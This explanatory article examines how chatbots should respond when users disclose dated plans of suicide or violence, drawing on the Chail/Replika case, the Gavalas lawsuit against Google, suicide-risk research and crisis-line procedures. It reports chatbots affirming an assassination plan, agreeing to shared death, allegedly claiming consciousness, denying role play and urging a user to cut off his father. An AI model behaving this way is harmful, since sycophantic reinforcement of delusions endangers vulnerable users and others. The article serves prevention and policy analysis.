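# How a conversational AI should respond when a user discloses a plan with a date

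## What it means to disclose a dated plan to a chatbot

A chatbot, or conversational AI, is a program that answers a person's messages in ordinary language. Chatbots include general assistants, such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and companion apps such as Replika, where users create a character and talk to it as a friend or partner. People confide in these programs, sometimes for weeks, and occasionally a user says they intend to do something dangerous on a particular day. By then the program may have agreed many times with the beliefs behind the plan. Clinicians, companies and courts have only begun to work out how the program should reply and whether anyone else should be told, largely in response to cases in which someone died or nearly did.

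### Two cases

On 2 December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, a 19-year-old former supermarket worker, joined Replika and created a companion named Sarai. On Christmas morning, a police officer came across him in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, masked and armed, and Chail told the officer he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, one of them under the Treason Act 1842. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) goes through his conversations with Sarai almost day by day.

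On 5 December Chail told the chatbot, Sarai, that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. It answered "I'm impressed" and "Absolutely I do", according to messages the prosecutor read in court (The Journal, 2023). On 13 December he asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, and the chatbot said it did not think so. On 17 December he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and it replied "That's very wise" (The New Daily, 2023). On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target sooner than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that he could. On 24 December he wrote that he would die the next day. The chatbot answered that it would never let that happen, but agreed that the two of them would be united in death.

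Nobody else knew Chail's target or date beforehand. He had told his family that he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines, and he wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai. At 08:06 on Christmas Day, when he was already inside the grounds, about thirty people, including his sister, received a video announcing what he meant to do. By then, the target had been in the chat log for eight days and the date since the day before.

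How much the chatbot contributed is harder to establish than the press coverage suggested. Chail had formed the idea of killing the Queen early in 2021, searched for the royal family's Christmas arrangements in September and bought his weapon in November, all before he had a Replika account, so he did not get the plan from Sarai. Two of the psychiatrists who gave evidence thought the conversations may have made him more determined to carry it out. Dr Brown, who treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, considered him lonely, depressed and psychotic, and so particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, did not think Chail was psychotic, but he also wrote that the app's supportive programming may have reinforced Chail's intentions. Their agreement carries some weight because they agreed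 on little else, but neither could say how large the effect was.

Some evidence also points the other way. On 11 December, when Chail wrote that he would probably die carrying out his purpose, the chatbot answered that his purpose was to live. Two months after his arrest, Chail told police that he had remembered those words in the castle grounds and given himself up because of them. Hilliard accepted this account. He sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, to begin in hospital, and found that by Christmas Chail had the delusion that he was communicating with an angel through the app.

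The claims in the second case are still allegations. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Jupiter, Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025 after about two months of conversation with Gemini. His father, Joel Gavalas, filed a 42-page complaint against Google and its parent company Alphabet in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) describes the complaint at length. Jonathan began using Gemini in August for shopping, writing and travel planning, during a difficult divorce. Within weeks, his father alleges, he was taking part in an elaborate story of federal agents, espionage and secret missions. In a passage reproduced in Wallman's *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide*, the complaint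 alleges that Gemini convinced him that it was a conscious superintelligence, that the two were in love, and that he had to lead a war to free it.

On 29 September, allegedly on Gemini's instructions, Jonathan Gavalas drove armed to a site near Miami airport to wait for a truck that never came. His father alleges that after further failed missions, the conversation turned to Jonathan's own death, which Gemini presented as a "transference" to a life together. Jonathan wrote several times that he was afraid of dying. The Decoder reported that the chatbot set a countdown. If that is right, Gemini supplied at least part of the timetable, which is an important difference from the case of Chail, who brought his date to the chatbot.

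Google wrote in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini had made clear that it was AI and had referred Jonathan Gavalas to a crisis hotline "many times", and conceded that its models are not perfect. A spokesperson also told reporters that the exchanges were fantasy role play. But Jonathan's father alleges in the complaint that in August Jonathan asked Gemini outright whether they were role-playing, and that Gemini said no and called his question a "classic dissociation response". Google has asked the judge to dismiss the case. In its July 2026 reply, as summarised in MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), Google argued that a plaintiff cannot base such a claim on a "hazard" found in words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose model, and that the First Amendment protects more than speakers. A ruling on these legal arguments would not settle what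 happened in the conversations.

The hotline referrals and the alleged story of missions could both have happened, because a chatbot can give out a crisis number in one message and continue the delusion in the next. The referral then comes from the same character that has been telling the user that outsiders are enemies. Joel Gavalas alleges that Gemini described him to his son as a foreign asset and advised his son to cut off contact.

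### From ideation to a dated plan

A dated plan is a stated intention to do a particular thing at a particular time. The time can be a calendar date or a phrase like "tonight", "after the wedding" or Chail's "tomorrow". Someone who writes "I can't go on like this" has disclosed distress but not a dated plan, because they have mentioned neither an act nor a time. Someone who writes that things will be different after Christmas has given a time but no act, so a reader would have to ask what they meant.

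People who work with suicide and violence distinguish between ideation (thinking about an act), intent (meaning to do it) and a plan (having worked out how or when). Chail had all three. By his own account, he had thought about harming the royal family since his schooldays. He formed the intention in early 2021, and his searches and purchases that autumn turned it into a plan. The three do not always come in that order. A person can work out every detail of an act without meaning to carry it out, or go from a first thought to an attempt with hardly any planning. A date is part of a plan and usually implies intent, but does not prove it.

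Real disclosures are harder to recognise than the definition suggests because people change their dates and use private language. On 22 December, Chail asked about going early. He phrased the question as a request for advice, but the reply he received that day concerned the timing of an attack. He also wrote to Sarai about his "purpose" and his "target", and told it that they might meet sooner than expected. The Gavalas complaint includes the word "transference", which no list of suicide terms would contain. Anyone who had read the preceding weeks of conversation would understand such phrases, but a reader who saw only the single message might take them for fiction or think them unimportant.

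The plans can be grouped by who might be hurt and whether the act can be reversed, which gives three kinds: self-harm, harm to others, and other acts that are hard to undo. A plan of self-harm endangers the user, whose cooperation any help depends on. A plan to harm others endangers someone outside the conversation who has no way of knowing about it. This affects how much secrecy the user can reasonably expect and, in some settings, how the law applies. Acts of the third kind, such as stopping a medicine, giving away savings, resigning, leaving the country, or breaking with one's family, are mostly legal and often nobody else's business. An adult may do any of these for good reasons. They belong in this category when the user is acting on a belief that the chatbot has helped to sustain and could not easily reverse the act a week later. One example is the alleged advice to Jonathan Gavalas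 to cut off his father, which mattered a good deal because it would have removed one of the people best placed to notice what was happening.

A plan can be of more than one kind. Chail told a nurse after his arrest that he did not consider himself suicidal, but that he knew he would die at the hands of others. Dr Hafferty, another of the psychiatrists, described the plan as a murder-suicide in which the castle guards would kill Chail. A reply that dealt only with the threat to the Queen, or only with his wish to die, would have missed part of what Chail disclosed on 24 December.

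### How agreement strengthens a belief

A language model, the part of a chatbot that produces text, writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far. If that conversation contains three weeks of agreement that a stranger's car is following the user, another agreement fits better than a sudden doubt. Training also encourages agreement, because developers tune models partly on which replies people prefer, and people tend to prefer being agreed with. Researchers call the resulting habit sycophancy. To the user, each confirmation looks like a second opinion, although it is largely their own opinion in better prose. If a chatbot companion that professes love is also the source of the user's mission, giving up the mission means losing the companion. Chail told Dr Brown that being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motive. As the conversation goes on, the belief also gathers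 names and past events that both sides treat as settled. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy organisation, told Chow that safeguards seem to grow more fragile as conversations get longer. She pointed to Google's decision in August 2025 to make Gemini's memory automatic and persistent as a potential factor in the Gavalas case.

In both records, the user voiced doubts. Chail asked whether he was delusional and received reassurance. Jonathan Gavalas allegedly asked whether it was all role play and received a diagnosis. A plain answer might have helped, but it might also have failed. On 18 December Chail suggested that Sarai loved him only because of its programming, and the chatbot answered, accurately, that it was an AI and "a robot through and through". The next day it told him that their love was real. Hilliard thought that Chail had tested reality on occasions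 like this one and had not accepted the results. Because the chatbot contradicted its honest answer within a day, this exchange does not show that correction is useless, but it is a reason to doubt that one correct sentence would have been enough. Two cases also cannot establish how common any of this is, which researchers have tried to measure from chat logs and with simulated users.

A chatbot is in an unusual position when a user tells it the date of a plan. A stranger who hears the same thing on a train had no part in the belief behind it. The stranger may respond badly, but can see the speaker's face, ask someone nearby for help or phone someone. A crisis counsellor also starts fresh, and has training and a supervisor. The chatbot can't see the user or turn to a colleague. It does know the history, often more of it than any living person does, and the user may trust it more than his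 family. It may also have spent weeks supporting the premise of the plan, so it can't be neutral now, because the user will take a bland reply as further agreement. But if it abruptly reverses itself, he may conclude that someone has tampered with the chatbot he sees as a friend. The chatbot can still use its influence for good, if Chail's account of why he gave himself up is true.

### Model, product and staff

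When someone says "the chatbot should have done something," "the chatbot" could mean at least three things: the model, the product built around it, or the company's staff. The model writes the reply. It can ask a question, decline to help, or give a crisis number, but it can do little else unless the company has connected it to other tools. The product is the app or website, including its memory, its age settings and usually some separate software that scans messages for signs of danger. It can show a helpline banner, store a note for later conversations, or lock an account, regardless of what the model writes. The staff can read a conversation, assess it, and contact someone outside the company.

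The Gavalas dispute is easier to follow if the model, the product and Google's staff are considered separately. Google's defence, that Gemini gave out a hotline number many times, concerns the model. The father's most striking figure concerns the product. Jonathan's messages about violence and self-harm allegedly set off 38 "sensitive query" flags inside Google, over five weeks according to Lior's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, and Google did not restrict the account. Yet the complaint also claims that "no self-harm detection was triggered" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Both claims can be true only if the flags were logged without triggering any further action, which seems to be what the complaint describes. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said in another Fortune report (2026) that it was unclear whether the most alarming conversations had ever reached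 Google's human reviewers.

A person who reads a disclosed plan may not be in a position to help. Companies have people read chats to improve the product as well as for safety. Google's *Chat AI Privacy Hub*, a privacy notice for one of its chat services, says that reviewers may read users' conversations, and that Google first disconnects those conversations from the users' accounts. This is a sensible privacy protection, but a reviewer who found a dated plan would not know from the text whose it was unless the user had given a name. Safety review has to keep the link to the account and happen before the date. Even staff who see a danger may act only on the user's account. OpenAI suspended the account of the future Tumbler Ridge attacker in Canada and reportedly did not tell the police.

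Sometimes the warning comes from software other than the chatbot. In a suit filed in November 2026, a North Carolina family alleges that Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school laptop, helped her plan her suicide over several months. According to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), the school's monitoring software flagged a document she had written and sent a crisis alert, so school staff and her father could step in. The family alleges that Google's products never issued an alert. The claims are unproven, but by the family's account, Gemini lacked the school system's means of alerting a particular adult who knew the child.

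### The Friday case

An invented example can keep the circumstances fixed while the plan varies. A man who lives alone has talked to a general assistant most evenings for several weeks. He believes that radio broadcasts carry messages meant for him. (Chail similarly told Sarai that he heard voices in the static of his car radio.) The assistant has agreed from the start, helped him note down the messages, and told him that few people would have noticed them. On a Tuesday evening, he tells the assistant what he is going to do on Friday.

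In version A, he says he will "join them". He does not mention dying, and the phrase could mean visiting a radio station. But for weeks "they" have been voices without bodies, so the phrase could also mean suicide.

In version B, he plans to "make the neighbour stop" because he has come to think that the man next door interferes with the signal. He may mean to knock on the door, complain to the landlord or assault the man, and the neighbour knows nothing about any of it.

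In version C, he says he will quit his medicine and drive to the transmitter. Neither is a crime. He doesn't say what the medicine is for, but stopping some medicines suddenly is dangerous in itself. If this one keeps his beliefs in check, he will be driving without it to a place he thinks has summoned him.

In all three versions, he has named a day, now three days away, but left out much else, including whether he has told anyone. The model can draw on the whole conversation, including its own agreement. The product may have flagged a message or two, but no staff member has read any of the conversation.

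## What a stated date says about risk

People tend to take a threat or a farewell more seriously when it comes with a date, for sensible reasons. Someone who has picked a time has usually moved beyond wondering whether to act. Anyone who wants to help also learns from the date how long they may have. Setting a date may even make the act more likely, because the person no longer has to decide when to start. Researchers have tested parts of this reasoning, but most asked about plans in general and did not record whether a plan had a date.

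### Where time enters the Columbia scale

Many clinicians ask about suicide with a structured interview, the *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (Posner, Brent and colleagues, 2009), which sorts suicidal thoughts into five items of rising severity. Item 1 is a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up. Item 2 is a thought of killing oneself, without a method, intent or plan. The interviewer always asks about these two, and asks about the rest only if the answer to item 2 is yes. Item 3 covers people who have thought of a method but have no plan and do not mean to act. Item 4 covers those who have some intention of acting but no specific plan. Item 5 covers those who have worked out at least some of the details of a plan and have some intent to carry it out.

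The definition of item 3 distinguishes a passing thought of a method from a "specific plan with time, place or method details worked out", so a date is one of several details that can turn a thought into a plan. Item 5, the top item, accepts a partly worked-out plan, so someone who has chosen a day and intends to act could arguably meet it without having said how. Someone who has imagined dying on a birthday but is sure they would never do it has a date but no intent, and does not meet item 5.

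The scale does not measure how close the date is. Someone who intends to act tonight and someone who intends to act next summer both fit item 5, though they need help on very different schedules. The interviewer does rate how often the thoughts come, how long they last, whether the person can stop them, what has held the person back, and the reasons for the thoughts.

A separate part of the interview covers behaviour, which includes attempts, attempts that the person or somebody else broke off, and preparatory acts. Preparatory acts include anything beyond words or thoughts, such as obtaining the means, giving away belongings or writing a note. In the short screening version, Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026), the interviewer asks about behaviour even if the person has just denied any thought of suicide, and then asks whether it happened in the past three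 months. Some plans that look merely unwise may be preparatory acts. A user who says he will give his things away on Saturday may be acting on an odd belief about possessions or preparing to die.

The man in version A of the Friday case, who says he will "join them", is hard to place on the scale. He has supplied a detail that belongs to item 5, but nobody has asked him the question in item 1. An assistant would be guessing if it treated "Friday" as proof of a suicide plan, or if it ignored what he said because he had not mentioned death. Posner and colleagues also intend the scale for people trained to use it, and leave the final decision to the interviewer's judgement.

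### How often people with a plan attempt suicide

The largest set of data comes from the World Health Organization's World Mental Health surveys, in which interviewers asked 84,850 adults in 17 countries whether they had ever seriously considered, planned or attempted suicide. About 9% had seriously considered it, and a third of those had made a plan. Among people who had considered suicide, 56% of those with a plan had made an attempt, compared with 15% of those without one. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of an attempt were 7.5 times as high among people who had made a plan.

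Smaller surveys point in the same direction, but their figures vary widely. *Mental health treatment use and perceived treatment need among suicide planners*, a study of adults in the United States, reports that 34% of planners attempted suicide. *Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, a German study, reports 39%, and *Methods and associations of suicidality in Kenyan high school students* reports 67%. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

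| Who answered | Attempted, among those with a plan | Attempted, among those with thoughts but no plan | Share of these attempts made without a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in 17 countries | 56% | 15% | 35% |
| Adults in the United States | 34% | 3% | 20% |
| Adolescents and young adults in Germany | 39% | about 11% | 24% |
| High-school students in Kenya | 67% | 32% | 28% |

The surveys used different samples and methods, so the rows are not a ranking of countries. In every survey, people who reported a plan attempted suicide more often, but a fifth to a third of the attempts came from people who had reported no plan.

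The 56% is not the chance that a person who discloses a plan today will act on it. The interviewers asked people to look back over decades, so the plan and the attempt could be years apart. People who died could not be interviewed, and someone who has made an attempt may remember the period before it as more deliberate than it was. None of the figures measures the risk on a particular day. For example, a person who planned to act in March, did not, and made an attempt two years later counts as a planner who attempted.

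In the 17-country surveys, the odds of a first unplanned attempt were about 175 times higher in the year when suicidal thoughts began than they were more than ten years later. For first planned attempts, the odds were about 168 times higher in the year when the plan began. Suicidal thoughts that began only a few weeks ago are therefore a reason for concern even if the person has no plan.

Asking people whether they have a plan also misses much of the planning they have done. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, researchers questioned 263 people who had thought about suicide but never acted on it. Two-thirds said they had never made a plan. When asked about particulars, 65% of these same people said they had thought of a method, 38% had thought of a place and 29% had made some preparation. They apparently meant something more complete by "plan" than the researchers did. A user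 who tells a chatbot "don't worry, I don't have a plan" may be using the word in the same way.

### Whether fixing a time makes an act more likely

Psychologists call the resolve to reach some end a goal intention. An implementation intention adds a decision about when, where and how to act, usually in the form "if situation Y comes up, I will do X". *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests and found that people who made such plans reached their goals more often. The effect was 0.65 standard deviations (d = 0.65), which means the average planner did better than roughly 74% of the people who had made no such plan.

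In most of these tests the comparison group already held the same goal, according to *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*. That makes the result more relevant to dated plans, because it resembles comparing a man who means to do something with a man who means to do it on Friday. The supposed mechanism also fits a dated plan. Once people have tied an act to a situation, they notice the situation more readily when it arrives, and the link prompts them to act. The man would not need to decide again when Friday comes.

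Later work has generally found smaller effects. Across 642 tests, they ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the outcome, and were larger when people used the if-then form, wanted the goal badly and rehearsed the plan. For healthy eating, *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* lists successive estimates of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26, the last of which fell to 0.12 after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, pooled 42 studies and found an effect of 0.31. Planning when and where to act seems to help people follow through, but probably by less than the 2006 figure suggests.

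It is uncertain whether this carries over to suicide or violence, and nobody can test it directly because no ethics board would let researchers assign people to plan a harmful act. The experiments mostly concern things like eating more vegetables, which people want to do but keep failing to do. *A cluster randomised controlled trial of implementation intentions to reduce smoking initiation* notes that only 6 of the original 94 studies dealt with behaviour that puts health at risk. A person thinking of suicide is often ambivalent about the goal itself. A date alone, such as "Friday", also falls short of an implementation intention because it leaves out what will prompt the act and how the person will carry it out.

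Some researchers nevertheless expect the effect to carry over. In *The integrated motivational–volitional model of suicidal behaviour*, O'Connor and Kirtley (2018) describe how a person gets from feeling defeated and trapped to thinking about suicide, and then from thinking to acting. Their model predicts that people with detailed if-then plans for suicide are more likely to attempt it. They also suggest that picturing one's own death works as a kind of rehearsal. In *Testing the integrated motivational–volitional model of suicidal behaviour among Danish adolescents*, Christiansen, Konieczna and colleagues (2026) questioned 203 young psychiatric outpatients and found that the factors supposed to turn thoughts into acts were more closely linked to past attempts than to thoughts alone. They measured impulsivity, mental imagery and several other factors, but not planning, so they did not test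 the prediction about if-then plans.

Clinicians have tried the same technique in reverse, by helping people plan what to do instead of harming themselves when a particular trigger occurs. In one trial, patients who made such plans reported fewer suicidal thoughts and acts three months later than patients who did not. But *Evidence that implementation intentions reduce self‐harm in the community* (Paterson, Elliott and colleagues, 2023), a randomised trial with 469 people, found no overall difference between the groups. If-then plans do not reliably change self-harm even when everyone involved wants them to. This is a further reason not to treat a date as a strong cause of the act.

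The research still supports a modest precaution. A strong wish, a concrete cue and rehearsal strengthened the effect, and a long conversation can supply all three. A chatbot that helps a user choose a time, or goes over the day with him several times, might make the plan firmer even if it never approves of it.

### How far anyone can predict what will happen

A statement about a plan describes the speaker's state of mind when they made it. In *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023) collected 20,255 phone reports over 42 days from 105 adults who had recently thought about suicide. For some of that time, they asked participants every ten minutes for an hour. Periods of severe suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. How strongly someone intended to act helped predict their intent for the next two or three hours, but not much beyond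 that. The desire to die was steadier and remained informative for about 20 hours.

The man in the Friday case discloses his plan on Tuesday evening, about three days ahead, so his intent then is a poor guide to how strong it will be on Friday. He may feel quite different by midnight. This is encouraging because it means a crisis can pass, but it also means the AI can't assume he is safe until Friday. His intent could rise sharply for an hour or two on Wednesday, and he might act then.

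People are moderately good at forecasting their own suicidal intent. Coppersmith, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Do people know how suicidal they will be?*, asked 94 adults each night to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly they would intend to kill themselves the next day. Their forecasts were exactly right on 57% of days, too high on 28% and too low on 15%. Some of the exact matches may well have been days when people correctly expected little or no intent. People overestimated their intent more often than they underestimated it, which fits the idea that many dated plans will not be carried out, but a listener cannot tell in advance on which days intent will be stronger than the person expected.

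A plan could still outlast the mood in which someone made it. If the research on implementation intentions applies at all, a person could reach Friday with little active wish to die and still respond to the day as a cue to act. The phone studies can't settle this because they measured how people felt, not whether a date they had set still influenced them.

Formal risk assessment also has a poor record. In 2017, Joseph Franklin and colleagues reviewed fifty years of research on risk factors. Christiansen and colleagues, summarising that review, write that these factors are poor at identifying who will go on to suicidal behaviour, often little better than chance. They also cite a pooled estimate that, of patients rated as high risk by assessment instruments, 16% went on to some form of suicidal behaviour and 5.5% died by suicide.

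Machine learning has not made suicide and self-harm reliably predictable. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms correctly classified as low risk 91% to 95% of the people who did not go on to harm themselves. But because suicide and self-harm are rare, only 6% to 17% of the people classified as high risk later harmed themselves or died by suicide. Spittal and colleagues also conclude that the algorithms classified more than half of the people who did so as low risk, and they advise against using them for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

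Those algorithms worked mainly from medical and insurance records, and many tried to predict a year or more ahead. They did not have a message in which the person said what they would do and when. Such a message is more direct evidence, and it should not be dismissed because predictions from hospital records are poor. The research is a better reason to oppose a chatbot that gives users a private risk score and uses it to decide whether to ask questions. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, note that a person can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation, and that both "low-risk" and "high-risk" labels can be wrong in ways that hurt people. Spittal and colleagues recommend that when patients come to hospital after self-harm, staff find out what each of them needs, whatever their supposed risk.

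### Warning behaviours before violence

People who assess threats of violence look at what a person does as well as what they say. In 2012 the American forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy and colleagues proposed a list of eight "warning behaviours". One is leakage, which means telling a third party about an intention to harm someone. Another is last-resort behaviour, in which a person comes to see violence as the only option left and feels pressed to act soon. The list also includes pathway behaviour (researching, preparing or starting to carry out an attack), fixation (a growing preoccupation with a person or cause) and identification (seeing oneself as a warrior, or as the heir of earlier attackers). The last three are novel aggression (a first act of violence that may serve as a test), an energy burst (a rise in activity connected with the target) and a direct threat to the target or the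 police.

Several of these warning behaviours appear in Chail's case. His searches and weapon purchase were pathway behaviour, calling himself an assassin looks like identification, and telling Sarai his target and date was leakage. Leakage has been useful to investigators because the person who hears it can report it, but Sarai was a chatbot with no way to alert anyone.

When a user threatens violence on a particular date, an assistant would learn more from asking why it has to be that day than from the day itself. A man who says Friday because he has the day off can easily postpone it, but one who says voices have chosen Friday and everything will be too late afterwards sounds much more like someone who believes he has run out of alternatives. In version B, where the man says he will "make the neighbour stop", it would also matter whether he has started watching the neighbour, confronted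 him before or obtained anything to use against him. A plan can be serious without a date if preparations are under way. OpenAI considers timing, along with target and means, when deciding whether to tell the police.

Meloy and colleagues drew up their list largely by studying people who had attacked, so it is better evidence of how attackers behave beforehand than of how likely someone who behaves that way is to attack. Angry people often say violent things to friends, and most don't act on them. Some of the behaviours are also hard to interpret from a chat alone. A burst of questions about a public figure could come from an attacker, a student or a fan.

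Delusions make risk harder to judge, but they do not make violence the expected outcome. When Simon Wessely and colleagues interviewed psychiatric inpatients with delusions in 1993, about half reported having acted on a false belief at least once, but violent acts were uncommon. People might move a bed away from a wall, refuse food, write to the authorities or travel somewhere. In Version C, the man quits his medicine and drives to the transmitter. This is closer to those ordinary acts than an attack would be, but it could still end badly.

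A companion study of the same kind of patients, by Alec Buchanan and colleagues, found that those who acted on their beliefs were more likely to have looked for supporting evidence and to know of some that seemed to fit. They were also more likely to feel sad, frightened or anxious because of the belief. The study predates chatbots by decades and shows only an association. But an assistant that has spent weeks helping a man write down messages from his radio has helped him collect what he takes to be evidence, and it should not assume that he won't act on his beliefs.

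### How many users, and how many false alarms

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the first large-scale estimates of how often such conversations happen. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users (1,500 per million) had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% (700 per million) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, but OpenAI did not say by how much, so the number of users who have a suicide plan driven by a delusion is unknown.

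The 0.15% includes intent without a plan and plans without a date. It also seems fairly high for a single week, since surveys in 21 countries found that about 0.6% of adults in the richer countries had made a suicide plan in the previous year. People in distress may be more likely than others to turn to a chatbot, the broader definition may explain the difference, or some of the 0.15% may be false alarms. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change such figures a good deal, and that a system has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of rare cases.

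An example with assumed error rates shows how large that problem can get. Suppose that a million people use a chatbot in a week and 1,500 of them have a suicide plan. A detector catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It finds 1,350 of the 1,500 and misses 150. But 998,500 users have no plan, and 1% of them is 9,985. The share of flags that are right is

1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) = 0.119,

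or about 12%. Seven out of eight people whom the detector flags have no plan. The 1% is generous to the detector, too. If a typical user sends 100 messages in a week and the software checks each one separately, it can afford to be wrong about only one harmless message in 10,000.

Now suppose that the company counts a flag only if the user has also given a date. Suppose too that this cuts false alarms tenfold, to about 999, but that only half of the 1,500 have given a date that the detector recognises. About 43% of the flags are then correct, but the company misses 750 people instead of 150. The table also shows the people whom the first detector flagged but the stricter rule dropped.

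| | People with a plan | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Flags with a date | 750 | 999 | 43% |
| Flags without a date | 600 | 8,986 | 6% |

On these assumptions, a date is useful evidence because it raises the chance that a flagged user has a plan from 12% to 43%. But a flagged user who has not named a date still has a 6% chance of having a plan (last row), about 40 times the rate among users in general. A company that treated a missing date as a sign of safety would ignore 600 people in that group.

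Flags for planned attacks would be wrong even more often, because such attacks are much rarer. If 10 users in a million were planning one, the same detector would catch 9 of them along with about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be right. Requiring a date would raise this to about one in 200, but if police went to every flagged address, nearly everyone they visited would still have no such plan.

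All these figures concern whether a user has a plan, not whether they will act on it, which is much harder to know. The error rates were not measured on any real system. If many dated messages turned out to be from novels, jokes and song lyrics, the tenfold cut in false alarms would shrink. The trade-off would remain, because any rule that requires more evidence before responding will miss some people who have a plan but give less evidence of it.

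### What a date justifies

The trade-off is much easier to accept when a false alarm does little harm. If a chatbot asks a user what they mean and whether they are thinking of killing themselves, a false alarm means one awkward question. The chatbot could reasonably ask all 11,335 people in the example, whether or not they gave a date. Crisis-line counsellors ask about timing even if the caller hasn't mentioned it. Calling the police or a relative does far more harm when the alarm is false, so it needs better evidence, and a date is only part of that evidence.

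A stated date justifies asking at once. In the Friday case, the assistant should find out on Tuesday evening what the man means by joining "them", because he may not come back on Thursday and his intent may peak before Friday. The date also justifies more caution for the rest of the conversation. A request for directions or opening hours that would have been harmless last week may now be a request for help with the plan. The assistant has reason to ask why he chose that day, whether he has begun to prepare and whether anyone else knows, but it does not yet have grounds to tell him, or to record, that he is certain to act.

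If the same man had said he would join them "one day", the assistant would have less reason to think he had decided anything. It would still not know whether he meant to die, and it should ask him that evening.

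## What crisis lines ask and do when a caller names a time

Crisis lines regularly hear statements like the one the man makes on Tuesday evening, from people they can't see and may never speak to again. Their written procedures are the closest thing chatbot developers have to a tested model. The main American and British services ask similar questions but disagree about what to do when a caller refuses help.

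### The 988 Lifeline's procedure

In the United States, anyone who calls or texts 988 reaches the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 local centres. The nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health runs it with federal funding. Every centre must have rules consistent with the Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2022, revised June 2024). A supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, explains the policy's key terms.

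The counsellor begins with "active engagement", which means deliberately building enough of a relationship that the caller will help keep themselves safe. This comes first because the later steps depend on the caller answering honestly.

Within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text chat, the counsellor asks every caller whether they have had "any thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today" and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Someone who has already harmed themselves may need an ambulance before any more conversation. The counsellor can change the wording of the questions but has to get the same information.

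If the caller has had thoughts of suicide, the counsellor explores four areas: desire, intent, capability and buffers. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) lists what belongs under each. Desire includes hopelessness, psychological pain and reasons for dying. Intent includes a plan, preparations and an attempt already under way. Capability is what makes a person more able to act, such as earlier attempts, intoxication, available means and being out of touch with reality. Buffers are what may hold someone back, such as people nearby, plans for the future or a sense of purpose.

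The counsellor then decides whether the caller is at imminent risk. The 988 Lifeline defines this as a "close temporal connection" between the caller's present state and actions that could lead to suicide. The counsellor must believe that, if nobody acts, the caller will probably be seriously hurt or die "in the very near future". A caller who wants to die, intends to die and is capable of suicide may meet the definition.

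Even then, the counsellor has to look for the least invasive intervention that will keep the caller safe. They might write a safety plan together, listing warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, people to contact, professional help and ways to make the surroundings safer. A friend might come over, or a mobile crisis team might visit. The counsellor calls emergency services without consent only if a caller at imminent risk still can't or won't help keep themselves safe, or if an attempt is in progress. In those cases, the 988 Lifeline requires the counsellor to request help.

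Counsellors are not supposed to make this decision alone. A supervisor, not just a colleague of the same rank, has to be available at all hours. After requesting emergency services, the centre must try to confirm that responders reached the person. A supervisor later reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours.

### How soon is imminent?

The Lifeline asks about "the past few days" and "today", and its definition of imminent risk refers to the very near future without specifying a number of hours or days. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper for Vibrant, acknowledges that the Lifeline still needs to clarify what "close" and "very short time frame" mean. It also quotes an earlier argument that the word "imminence" gives clinicians and courts a false sense of certainty.

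Suppose the man in the Friday case says on Tuesday that he wants to die, means to do it on Friday and has what he needs. Both following the policy, one counsellor could decide that three days is soon enough to count as imminent, and another could decide that there is time for a safety plan and an appointment on Wednesday.

In practice, counsellors seem to treat a plan to act within hours differently from other plans. Drapeau describes a study of 172 calls from people worried about somebody else, in which emergency services were more likely to become involved if the person at risk planned to act within a few hours, or if nobody could rule that out.

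Crisis Text Line, an American service whose volunteers reply by text message, asks about suicidal thoughts, then a plan, access to means and finally an imminent timeframe. The service says it always asks about all four as a way of taking texters seriously (Crisis Text Line, 2020). According to its *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023), about 20% of conversations involved some suicidal thoughts, but only 3% met all four conditions. Volunteers calmed the situation during the conversation in 69% of those cases and asked for emergency services in the rest. These self-reported figures show how conversations ended, not what texters did afterward.

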